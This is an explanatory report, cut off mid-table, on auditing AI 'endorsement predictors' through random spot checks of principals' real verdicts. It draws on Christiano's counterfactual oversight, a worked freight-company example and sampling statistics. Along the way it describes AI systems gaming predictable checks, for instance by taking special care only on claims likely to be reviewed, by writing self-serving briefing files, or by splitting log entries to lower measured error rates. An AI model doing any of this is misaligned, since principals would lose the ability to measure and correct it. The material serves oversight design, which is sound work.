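# Checking predicted approval against the real judgments of randomly sampled principals

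## What an endorsement predictor is and why it needs checking

An endorsement predictor is a model that predicts whether the people in charge of an organization would approve a given decision. It is meant for AI-run organizations, where AI systems rather than employees make most of the everyday decisions, such as what price to quote or whether to settle a customer's complaint. The people in charge are called principals, meaning the people or bodies on whose behalf the organization acts, such as an owner, a board or a government minister. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal gives a task to an agent and bears the consequences of what the agent does.

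In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo distinguish delegating to capable AI systems from supervising them. The principals of an AI-run organization have already delegated but struggle to supervise, and the predictor is a tool for supervision. For each decision, it gives a predicted approval, either as a yes or no or as a probability. If it gives a probability, someone has to set the threshold above which a decision counts as endorsed.

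Principals use a model because they have too many decisions to review. A board that meets once a month cannot read a thousand decisions a day, and would probably read them badly if it tried. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same dilemma for single software agents, which can ask for approval so often that users click "approve" by reflex, or so rarely that they can do irreversible damage. It describes a remedy in which rules block some actions and allow others, and a person reviews only the rest. This works as long as the rules sort actions accurately. An endorsement predictor goes further by replacing the person's answer with the model's guess, as some coding tools already do.

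Under this arrangement, nobody sees the predictor's errors. When it endorses a decision that the board would have stopped, the decision goes ahead and the board never hears of it. To find out how often this happens, someone has to put some of the decisions to the board and compare its answers with the predictions.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

The idea of acting on predicted approval, and asking the human only now and then, goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It first appeared on his Medium blog about AI control, according to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Arbital's copy of the post, *Human in counterfactual loop*, is undated, but the idea dates from the summer of 2015 or earlier. On 2 July of that year, Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that the Future of Life Institute,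 a Boston nonprofit, had chosen 37 projects to fund. The institute's own announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists Christiano's project, which was to study systems whose behavior depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. The grant was for $50,000, according to the institute's page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023).

Christiano noted that people usually discussed three kinds of supervision. A system can run with no human at all, it can do what a human tells it ("in the loop"), or it can run while a human watches and may override it ("on the loop"). Christiano proposed a fourth. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time in the example. The system sends the case and the relevant context to a human only if the coin comes up heads, and the answer may arrive long after the system has acted.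 Whether the coin comes up heads or tails, the system predicts what the human would say if it had come up heads, and treats that prediction as though the human had said it.

Christiano keeps a human in the scheme, even a mostly hypothetical one, because people often cannot write down everything they care about. For example, a trading system might follow the simple rule of buying whatever it expects to rise in price by the next day. Some of those purchases could leave the owner with an asset that nobody is allowed to sell, or cause legal or political trouble. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, but a person shown a particular purchase might well object to it. A good predictor of that person's objections would cover cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

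Because consultations are rare, one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a case that a machine settled in seconds. A group can also take the person's place, and Christiano even imagined a "democracy-in-the-loop". This matters for organizations, because a board deliberates too slowly to take part in an ordinary approval loop.

The scheme works only if the predictor cannot predict the coin. Suppose the checks always fell on decisions made during office hours, and the predictor had access to the time of day. It could learn the principals' views on daytime decisions and do well on every check, while its predictions at night were badly wrong and nobody noticed. Let *X* be all the information the predictor has about a decision, *Y* the verdict the human would give if asked, and *C* the coin. The checks supply evidence about P(*Y* = approve | *X*, *C* = heads). The system needs P(*Y*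 = approve | *X*) for all decisions, including the ones it never sends to anyone. The two are equal if the coin is independent of *X* and *Y* together, and they can differ if it is not.

Christiano drew a strong conclusion from this in a follow-up post on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The cases for a human to label are chosen after the system has dealt with them. If the system cannot predict that choice, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases "really must behave well" on the others. That is a little too strong for a finite number of checks. Random selection removes any systematic difference between checked and unchecked decisions, but a sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, and only more checks reduce that risk. Christiano also doubted that researchers would ever really need a cryptographic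 random number generator to choose the cases, but an auditor has little reason not to use one, since an unpredictable draw takes almost no effort.

Christiano gives two reasons why the chance of heads should not fall to zero once the predictor is good. The first is that the human must stay in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. Christiano calls this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person and not to each machine. One operator could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day or even a month. The second is that the system needs training data, though a sophisticated system needs little. From the remark "Please be careful with those boxes", it can infer that the speaker would object to any plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult the human regularly, but many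 similar systems can share what they learn so that each needs to consult less often.

How much human feedback a learning system needs is an empirical question, and the figures people have considered differ enormously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-authored, asks whether a system that gets its reward on a random 10% of episodes could learn nearly as fast as one that gets it every time. This 10% rate is ten thousand times the rate in the coin example.

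An audit has a third reason for asking, which is to measure how often the predictor is wrong. In Christiano's scheme, the human's answers mainly serve to train the predictor, but even a predictor that needed no more training would still need its error rate measured. Christiano came close to this idea in suggesting that one could record the circumstances of a decision and then test whether an AI or a human better predicts the outcome of long deliberation. The post also divides the failures of a system with a strong predictor into failures of prediction and failures that would have happened under human oversight too. Comparing predictions with real verdicts can uncover only failures of prediction. It would not flag a disastrous contract that the board itself would have approved, because the prediction and the verdict would agree.

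The comparison is also worthless if the prediction has influenced the verdict. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates Christiano's proposal and makes explicit that whoever produces the human label may see the question but must not see the model's answer, because the prediction could otherwise confirm itself. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the label still comes from the physical world, which is never fully cut off from the model, and Wei Dai came to accept part of the objection. Similarly, an auditor can hide one prediction from a company's board, but the thousands of decisions that earlier predictions let through will have partly shaped the board's idea of normal business.

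### The freight company

AI systems might run a freight company under a five-member board, which is their principal. The systems quote rates, book trucks, settle damage claims and drop unreliable carriers, making 100,000 decisions in a quarter. Even at a minute each, reading them all would take 1,667 hours, or 333 hours per member if the five split the work. Christiano's coin, with a 0.001% chance of selecting each decision, would show the board too few. The board would see one decision a quarter on average, and none in more than a third of quarters.

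The company therefore has an endorsement predictor, which gives every decision a yes or a no. It endorses 96,000 decisions and rejects 4,000. Now suppose, as nobody in the company can, that the board's verdict on every one of the 100,000 is known:

| | Board would approve | Board would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor endorses | 94,080 | 1,920 | 96,000 |
| Predictor rejects | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
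| Total | 95,680 | 4,320 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the table. The true approval rate is the share of all decisions that the board would approve, which is 95,680 out of 100,000, or 95.68%. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions where the prediction matches the verdict. Both are favorable in 94,080 decisions and both are unfavorable in 2,400, so the rate is 96,480 out of 100,000, or 96.48%.

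The board would reject 1,920 of the 96,000 decisions that the predictor endorses, so the false endorsement rate is 2%. Those 1,920 decisions are also 44.4% of the 4,320 that the board would reject, and this share is the missed-rejection rate.

The 2% and the 44.4% count the same 1,920 decisions, first as a share of the very large number of endorsed decisions and then as a share of the small number of objectionable ones. Both figures are correct, but they could give a director quite different impressions of the predictor. The 2% indicates how far to trust an endorsement, while the 44.4% indicates how well the predictor works as a safeguard. Nearly half of the decisions the board would have stopped go through, which is about 21 a day.

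People tend to quote the agreement rate first, but it is the least informative of the four figures. A predictor that endorsed everything would agree with the board 95.68% of the time, because that is how often the board approves. The actual predictor does better by 0.8 percentage points, or 800 decisions, because it correctly rejects 2,400 and wrongly rejects 1,600. But the predictor that endorsed everything would be a much worse safeguard, with a missed-rejection rate of 100% and a false endorsement rate of 4.32%, more than double the actual predictor's.

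Most published comparisons of AI and human judgments concern AI judges of text or of single tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses an AI judge to test whether AI agents that run errands for a user go beyond what the user allowed. A human annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts checked it by labelling a stratified sample of 100 runs, drawn separately from groups set in advance. The judge and the annotator agreed on all 100 runs about whether the agent had finished the task, and on 97 about whether it had overstepped. How good 97 is depends on how many of the 100 runs involved overstepping. If few did, a judge that cleared every run would also score well.

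One of the three disagreements shows what such errors can look like. A user had asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge classed the additions as harmless context. They disagreed only about how far the permission reached, which in a company is for the principals to decide. The annotator in this test was not the user, so the 97% measures agreement with an outside reader of the instructions, and we can't assume a model would predict a board's judgments equally well.

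The freight company's auditor knows only the table's row totals, which come from running the predictor on every decision. It predicted that the board would endorse 96,000 decisions and reject 4,000. The auditor doesn't know how many decisions in each row the board would actually reject. Those two numbers would be enough to fill in the rest of the table and calculate all four rates. They depend on the board's own judgments, so the auditor must estimate them by asking the board about a sample of decisions.

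In a spot check, the company enters each decision in the decision log, the full list from which the auditor will draw, and records the predictor's verdict beside it. The auditor then draws decisions at random, each with a known chance of selection, by a method whose result neither the predictor nor the company's other AI systems can foresee. The board receives each drawn decision with its context but without the prediction, and gives its real judgment, meaning its verdict under a procedure the auditor fixed beforehand. The auditor compares these judgments with the predictions and uses the result to estimate the rates for the whole log.

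## Getting a real judgment from the principals

The simplest way to collect the board's verdicts would be to show each sampled decision with "approve" and "reject" buttons and record the click. Coding tools already work like this, and the results suggest that a click is a poor standard for testing a predictor. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, can ask its user for permission before each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, allows or blocks each action instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the classifier with human reviewers.

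Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on a mock project, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

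The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked, so the two agreed on only 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23.5%. An auditor who treated the testers' clicks as the truth would have recorded 800 correct blocks as errors. A predictor trained to imitate the clicks would have earned a much better score while letting most of the dangerous commands through.

The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been more careless than a working developer. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the tool that contains the classifier. But its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the test. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A board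 should therefore see sampled decisions in a form more like a plan than a permission prompt, in plain language and a few at a time.

Even a careful reader can't tell from some prompts what they would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

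The procedure can change the judgment too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through the same simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved these overreaching actions 40% of the time. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and mostly chose "ask". They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the second group's rules had already settled some cases and Yan added some of its members without random assignment. But even in the first group, outcomes matched the preferences people had stated beforehand only about 75% of the time.

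Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults, who often wanted AI to do much of the work while a human kept some oversight or final authority. An approve button formally gives people that authority, but an auditor needs evidence that they used it. The auditor should therefore write down, before sampling any decisions, who will judge them and how.

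### Whose verdict, and on what question

Board members disagree, and so do small groups of people with similar training. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent proposes an action on a user's behalf. Three computer science students decided separately whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7. If an auditor consulted one director instead of the whole board, some of the apparent prediction errors would probably come from the choice of director.

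When a board is divided, the obvious rule is the one the company already uses. If three of five directors can approve a contract, three approvals make the real judgment an approval, but if any director can veto it, one rejection is enough to reject it. The choice of rule can greatly change the measured agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared GPT-4's theme labels for quotations from community discussions with labels from five people per quotation. When a human label counted if three of the five had chosen it, the human labels covered 40% of GPT-4's. Requiring four people lowered the figure to 24%, and requiring all five lowered it to 8%, with the same individual answers and GPT-4 labels throughout. The auditor should fix the voting rule in advance and keep the individual votes, so that a 3–2 approval can be distinguished from a 5–0 one.

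The directors also need to judge the same thing the predictor estimates. A director may dislike a discount but think it too small to stop, and so answer no to both "Would you have approved this?" and "Would you have stopped this?" If the predictor estimates approval and the directors report what they would have stopped, the two can differ even when the predictor is right.

Small changes in wording can matter as well, at least for models. Pochampally gave ten AI models the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including one that was shorter, one worded like a policy and one with the answer options in varying order. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by up to 4.2 percentage points for the steadiest model and 52.5 for the least steady. This test involved no human respondents, so it doesn't show how far a director's answers would move, but it is directly relevant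 to the predictor, which is also a model. An auditor should freeze the predictor's instructions along with the board's question, since rewording either could change the result. Varying the order of the options brought the models' answers closer to the students' votes, and doing the same for directors would take almost no effort.

The same benchmark gives a reason not to save the board's time by having a second AI model stand in for it. Some pairs of scenarios differed only in the user's request, so the same action was within the request in one scenario and beyond it in the other. When the action went beyond the request, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. The students treated the limits of the request as a matter of judgment, not as the firm rule the models followed. A board may be stricter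 or more lenient than three students, and the only way to find out is to ask the board.

### The briefing file

The directors judge a decision from a file, so whoever writes the file can influence their verdict. If the freight company's claims system wrote its own files, it could leave out the customer's photographs of the damage and get approvals that the board would withdraw if it saw them. This could happen by accident, since a system that overlooked the photographs when it settled the claim might well overlook them again when it described the settlement.

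Giving the job to a different AI model doesn't fully solve this. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 US participants each talked with one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals, and a control group talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, so a file from another company's model might push the board in the same direction. This result is reason enough to keep persuasive summaries out of the file, even though a conversation about tax policy is quite different from a written file about a damaged pallet.

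A safer file follows a fixed template, which the auditor's staff fill in from the original records. For a damage claim, the file would list the amount, the evidence, the contract terms, the alternatives and whether the company could reverse the payment. It would describe effects, such as "the customer receives $4,000 and gives up the right to sue", and attach the records for any director who wants to check. Longer files take more of the directors' time, so the template has to be selective.

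The file must also hide the predicted verdict. An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations, supports Wei Dai's rule that the person giving the label must not see the model's answer. Some people labelled quotations unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels and were free to ignore them. The experimenters then compared the same GPT-4 labels with each set of human labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for finding the right labels and for avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions.

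The people who saw suggestions weren't obviously careless. They worked no faster than the others and did about as well on questions that checked their understanding. They also tended to feel more confident. The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task. Directors who know their business may be harder to sway, but it would be unwise for an audit to assume so.

Removing the prediction from the file may not hide it. If the freight company carries out decisions predicted to win approval and blocks those predicted to be rejected, any sign that a decision went ahead, such as a delivery receipt, reveals the prediction. The file should therefore contain only what the company knew just before the decision.

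For the same reason, the directors should judge a decision without knowing how it turned out. A director who knows the result has information that the predictor never had, and may disagree with the prediction only because a reasonable booking happened to end in a crash or a reckless one happened to make money. Blocked decisions have no outcome, so directors who knew the results would also be judging endorsed and rejected decisions on different kinds of evidence. If the board wants to learn from outcomes, the auditor can record the directors' verdicts before revealing the result and asking again, but only the first answers count as the real judgment. Directors who already know how a case ended, as they may if it was large or recent, should say so.

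### Allowing "cannot tell"

A director might be unable to answer yes or no for some files, either because a fact is missing or because approval and rejection both seem reasonable. The form should offer these as separate answers. The auditor can look up a missing fact and return the case to the director, but no fact will settle a case in which the director finds both decisions reasonable.

Forcing people to pick one answer can distort a comparison between their judgments and a model's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers choose an AI judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. Two people who both find "yes" and "no" reasonable may give different answers if they have to pick one, and a model may break the tie differently from people. In the study, five commercial models rated texts for toxicity.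 The judge that the usual methods ranked best performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for cases with more than one reasonable answer.

Discarding the unclear cases is no better, because they are likely to be the hard ones. The US Food and Drug Administration addressed a similar problem with medical tests in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. It advised against dropping equivocal results and suggested calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative.

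An auditor can bound the effect of equivocal verdicts by counting them all as approvals, then all as rejections. Suppose the board reviews 400 endorsed decisions, rejects 8 and answers "cannot tell" on 12. The false endorsement rate is 2% if the 12 count as approvals and 5% if they count as rejections. Dropping them gives 8 out of 388, or 2.1%, but that single figure leaves out the uncertainty from the 12 unresolved cases.

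### Actual approval and fully informed approval

Even with a sound procedure, the auditor has to decide which approval to measure. Suppose the freight company drops a carrier for repeated late deliveries, and the board approves without knowing that the company's own booking errors caused the delays. A prediction of approval matches the board's actual verdict, but it may well be wrong about what the board would approve if fully informed.

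Both targets are legitimate. Actual approval shows whether the predictor can stand in for the board as it is, with its usual information and habits. Fully informed approval is closer to what the board wants from the company, but nobody can observe it directly. An audit report should state which target it uses, because a predictor trained on the board's past verdicts could predict actual approval well and informed approval badly.

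Better briefing can narrow the gap, and deliberative polling offers some evidence of how. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had more time and information. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with opposing views and answer the same poll again. As Hewitt and colleagues recount, average opinions often shift substantially, participants learn more about the subject, and the process can reduce polarization on complex policy questions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to how far participants take up well-reasoned arguments, which suggests that the shifts are not just a response to group pressure.

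Deliberation can also lead people to approve something on a condition. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but in deliberation they were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring approval before an action becomes final. A director might move from "no" to "yes, if the customer signs first". The audit needs a rule for such answers, and the simplest is to count the decision as rejected if the company didn't meet the condition.

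To measure the effect of extra briefing, an auditor needs a comparison group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* mentions control groups in an October 2025 poll on AI regulation. The freight company's auditor could randomly give half of the sampled decisions an ordinary file and the other half a fuller file and a discussion. If the board rejected 2% of endorsed decisions with the ordinary file and 5% with the fuller one, the three-point difference would estimate the net effect of the extra briefing. It would count against the predictor only if the predictor were meant to predict informed approval.

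Conversations with an AI model are not an established substitute for deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues found that such conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls but, unlike the polls, did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

A briefing can't fully inform the board, because it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. The choice of which facts to include can also affect the board's verdict. Nor can a briefing settle every disagreement about values. Two directors who know everything about a claim may still differ on whether to risk a lawsuit to save $4,000. Deliberative polls concern the public's views on policy, so applying their findings to a board's verdicts on individual freight decisions is an extrapolation.

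### Label noise

Even a well-briefed director may approve a decision on Monday and reject the same one on Thursday without having changed their mind. This variation is called label noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured it in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the layout to make the repeats harder to recognize. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants in the analysis gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on contested pairs. Five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

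More time didn't seem to help, since people took longer over the answers on contested pairs that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal according to a statistical model of their own priorities. They spent seconds on imaginary cases, so their error rates may not apply to a board, but the pattern suggests that judgments will be noisiest on close calls.

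The auditor can measure noise by slipping some decisions into the pile twice. Let *e* be the chance that a single reading departs from the director's settled view, and suppose that *e* is the same for every case and that the two readings err independently. The readings contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If a director contradicts an earlier verdict on 4% of repeated cases, then

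2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.04, so *e* = (1 − √0.92) / 2 ≈ 0.0204.

Each reading therefore errs about 2.04% of the time. Suppose the freight company's predictor were perfect and the board's settled view favored all 96,000 endorsed decisions. A single reading of each decision would still produce about 1,960 mistaken rejections, enough to account for the example's whole 2% false endorsement rate.

If the true false endorsement rate is *p*, the rate measured from single readings will average *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*). A true rate of 2% would appear as about 3.96%. An auditor can invert this formula to correct the measured rate, but only with a good estimate of *e*. Four contradictions in 100 repeated cases are compatible with any *e* from about 0.6% to 5%. The repeated readings should also be close together in time, since a director's views can change.

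Consistency alone doesn't show that a director is reading carefully, because a director who approves everything is also consistent. Repeating cases reveals random slips, but detecting habitual approval requires other methods, such as planted test decisions.

Repeated readings quickly reduce random slips. If a director reads each decision three times and the majority answer counts, the error rate falls from 2.04% to about 0.12%, or roughly 118 mistaken rejections in 96,000 decisions. The third reading is necessary only when the first two disagree, so the average decision needs 2.04 readings. The calculation assumes that the director doesn't remember the earlier answers, which is a good reason to space the readings out and mix them with other cases.

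A panel can do the same job. If five directors share the same settled view and each errs independently 2.04% of the time, a majority will be wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000. Real panels will do worse, because directors who read the same misleading file will tend to make the same mistake. A split vote may also reflect a real difference of opinion, which more readings won't remove.

### A second look

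A remedy that takes less work is to review only some of the verdicts again, more carefully. Reviewing only the cases where the board and the predictor disagreed biases the result, because a second look can turn a disagreement into an agreement, while any agreement that was wrong is still counted as correct. The measured false endorsement rate can therefore fall but not rise.

Suppose the board reviews 1,000 endorsed decisions, 40 of which it would reject on careful reading. Reading quickly, the directors reject 20 of those and approve the other 20. If only the 20 disagreements get a second look, all of them are confirmed, and the auditor reports a false endorsement rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. If the auditor instead takes a random quarter of both groups, the second look covers 5 disagreements and 245 agreements. It confirms the 5 and finds, on average, another 5 objections among the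 agreements. The total is 10 out of 250, or the correct 4%.

Medical testing has long had this problem, where it is called discrepant resolution. FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, and says that researchers must also resolve at least some of the agreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports using a third test on 86 results where a new test and an established one disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one 55 times, but the researchers rightly left every original result unchanged because they had retested only disagreements.

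Taking the same share of both groups keeps the arithmetic simple, because the cases under review then have the same make-up as the original sample. It also keeps the directors blind to the predictor's answers. If they saw only disagreements again, they would know that the predictor had given the opposite answer in every case that came back.

The FDA also requires the method that settles disagreements to be a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing the truth. No one has more authority than the principals on whether they actually approve, so the closest equivalent is their own most careful reading, with the original records and enough time to use them.

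## Choosing which decisions the principals see

Suppose the freight company's directors agree to give 400 careful verdicts a quarter, and the log contains 100,000 decisions. The auditor has to choose which 400 decisions to show them, and that choice determines whether the auditor can learn anything from the verdicts about the other 99,600.

### The decision log

A sample can represent only the list it is drawn from, so the auditor needs a log that contains every decision once. This requires a rule for what counts as one decision. A workable rule is to log each commitment that the board could have approved or stopped separately. Quoting a rate to a customer would count, but looking up the distance to calculate it would not. Someone other than the audited systems should write the rule, because the choice of rule affects the results.

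For example, the booking system might start logging each of 10,000 routine bookings as three entries instead of one: choosing the carrier, confirming the price and sending the order. If the predictor endorses all of these and the board would too, the log gains 20,000 correctly endorsed entries. The false endorsement rate falls from 2% (1,920 out of 96,000) to 1.66% (1,920 out of 116,000), although the company is behaving as before.

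Splitting a decision can also hide what the board would object to. The directors might approve any one of 20 packaging orders at $10,000 each but reject a single purchase for $200,000. Such orders should share a reference number in the log, so that drawing any of them puts the whole purchase before the board. If the auditor draws each entry independently with probability 0.004, the chance of drawing at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 7.7%, and the auditor has to use that figure rather than 0.004 as the purchase's inclusion probability.

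Missing entries are a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose the company's systems made another 2,000 decisions without logging them, and the board would reject half of those. The board would then reject 5,320 of 102,000 decisions, or 5.2%, but an audit of the log would find 4.32% even if the directors read every entry. Decisions not to act are especially easy to leave out. If a claims system never answers a complaint, the directors might object, but there is no payment or message to trigger an entry. The auditor can look for gaps by checking that each payment or complaint in records the systems don't control, such as bank statements and customers' emails, has a matching entry in the log.

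Each entry should also record what the company knew when it made the decision. The auditor needs this for the directors' file and may not be able to reconstruct it weeks later from records that have changed.

### An unpredictable draw

Like Christiano's coin, the draw has to be unpredictable, so it should come after the company has recorded a decision and can no longer alter the entry. A claims system that could predict which claims the board would read could handle them with special care. It could learn to do this without being deceptive if its training rewarded good results on reviewed claims.

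The company can prevent this by sending the auditor a nightly hash of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. When the quarter ends, the auditor generates a random seed. A fixed formula combines the seed with each entry's number to produce a value between 0 and 1, and the auditor takes the 400 entries with the lowest values. The auditor can then publish the seed so anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the cases by hand.

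Trying to spread the checks evenly can make them easier to guess. An auditor who draws a few decisions each day might favor departments that haven't come up lately, and the company's systems could notice. *Self-Balancing Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies samplers that make this kind of correction and measures how often an adversary who has seen the earlier draws could guess the next one. In the simplest case, where a blind guess is right half the time, the adversary's advantage grows with the square root of the correction's strength, so making the correction 100 times weaker reduces the advantage only about tenfold. If the auditor instead draws every department's share at once, after the log has closed, the spread is even and there are no earlier draws to learn from.

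### Why doubtful cases are not enough

Reviewing decisions that already look doubtful, such as those the predictor rejects or customers complain about, may be a good way to find problems, but the board can't learn from these decisions alone how often the predictor is wrong. If the board read all 4,000 decisions that the predictor rejects, it would find the 1,600 that it would have approved, but none of the 1,920 that the predictor wrongly endorses.

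Adding cases where the predicted approval is close to 50% helps only if the predictor's errors tend to be among those cases. A predictor that has no examples of the board's reaction to a new customs rule might predict a 99% chance of approval for every affected shipment, and a review of uncertain cases would not include those shipments.

A similar blind spot arises when companies use automatic tests to decide on product changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a gate, a rule based on how much a change improves an AI system's score on an offline test. The company releases the change if the score rises enough and drops it if the score falls enough. Changes in between go to an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and measures the real effect. Once the company uses the gate, it no longer learns the real effects of changes it releases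 on the score alone.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that data from the A/B-tested changes can't fill this gap. For any failure rate among the released changes, from 0% to 100%, one can construct a case in which the A/B-tested changes look exactly as the company's model predicts. No statistical test on the A/B-tested changes alone could tell these cases apart.

A simulation shows how much this can matter. The gate was meant to ensure that at most 10% of released changes failed to help users. From the seventh period on, large gains in test score stopped bringing real improvements, as might happen if developers tuned a product to the test. The company kept releasing about 19 of the 150 changes proposed in each period, and 31% of those released did no good or did harm. A monitor that looked only at the A/B-tested changes detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. Noise in the scores put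 some affected changes in the A/B-tested group, but their effect there was usually too small to detect.

Schultzberg's remedy is to run an A/B test on a random share of the changes that the gate would release anyway. The test runs alongside the release, so it needn't cause a delay. Because the audited changes are chosen at random, their average effect should match the model's forecast for all released changes, which is a gain of 0.38 percentage points in the paper's running example. A persistent shortfall is evidence that the forecast no longer holds. In principle any share above zero works, and a larger one detects a break sooner. With a share of 40%, or about eight changes per period, a monitor of the same kind detected the break in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods.

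The company also has to act on the audits. Without audits, the simulated company released 59 harmful changes per run after the break. It released 31 when it used the audit results only to re-estimate the gate, and 23 when an alarm sent all later changes to A/B testing.

Applying this to a whole organization requires some care, because an A/B test measures what users do and a spot check records what a board thinks. But the freight company has the same gap in its knowledge. If the board saw only rejected or uncertain decisions, its verdicts on them could stay the same while its agreement with the confident endorsements fell sharply.

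A related problem, called selective labels, arises when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome that would show if the decision was right. In its classic form, the decision also depends on facts missing from the records. For example, a judge may release a defendant partly because of how the defendant behaved in court, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files look the same. Schultzberg notes that a gate is an easier case because it acts only on a recorded score. A company can extrapolate from the changes it tests if its model is right, but it needs audits to check the model. Random spot checks work in both cases because the auditor's draw doesn't depend on the reasons for the original decision.

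The directors can still read flagged cases to fix them. The auditor should either leave their verdicts on those cases out of the estimate or put flagged decisions in a separate stratum with a known inclusion probability.

### Simple random sampling and strata

In the simplest design, every decision has the same inclusion probability, which is 400/100,000 = 0.004 for the freight company. The share of sampled decisions that the board rejects then estimates the share it would reject in the whole log. On average, the 400 would include 384 decisions that the predictor endorses and 16 that it rejects. The board would reject about 8 of the 384. Sixteen cases provide very little information about how often the predictor wrongly rejects a decision, and a sample could easily contain 10 or 22 of them by chance.

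Stratified sampling removes that element of chance. The auditor divides the log into strata before the draw and takes a fixed number of decisions from each. Let stratum *h* contain *N_h* of the *N* decisions, and let *p̂_h* be the share of its sampled decisions that the board rejects. The estimate for the whole log is

*p̂* = Σ (*N_h*/*N*) *p̂_h*.

Under proportional allocation, each stratum gets the same share of the reviews as it has of the log, so *n_h* = *n* *N_h*/*N*. That gives exactly 384 and 16, which still leaves very few reviews of rejected decisions. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that makes the overall estimate as precise as possible for a given number of reviews:

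*n_h* = *n* × *N_h* *S_h* / Σ *N_k* *S_k*, where *S_h* = √(*p_h*(1 − *p_h*)).

Here *S_h* is the standard deviation of the verdicts within the stratum, counting a rejection as 1 and an approval as 0. A stratum gets more reviews if it is large or if its verdicts vary. If the board gave the same verdict on every decision in a stratum, one review would be enough to learn it.

| Stratum | Decisions | Board would reject | *S_h* | *N_h* *S_h* | Proportional | Neyman |
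|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor endorses | 96,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 13,440 | 384 | 349 |
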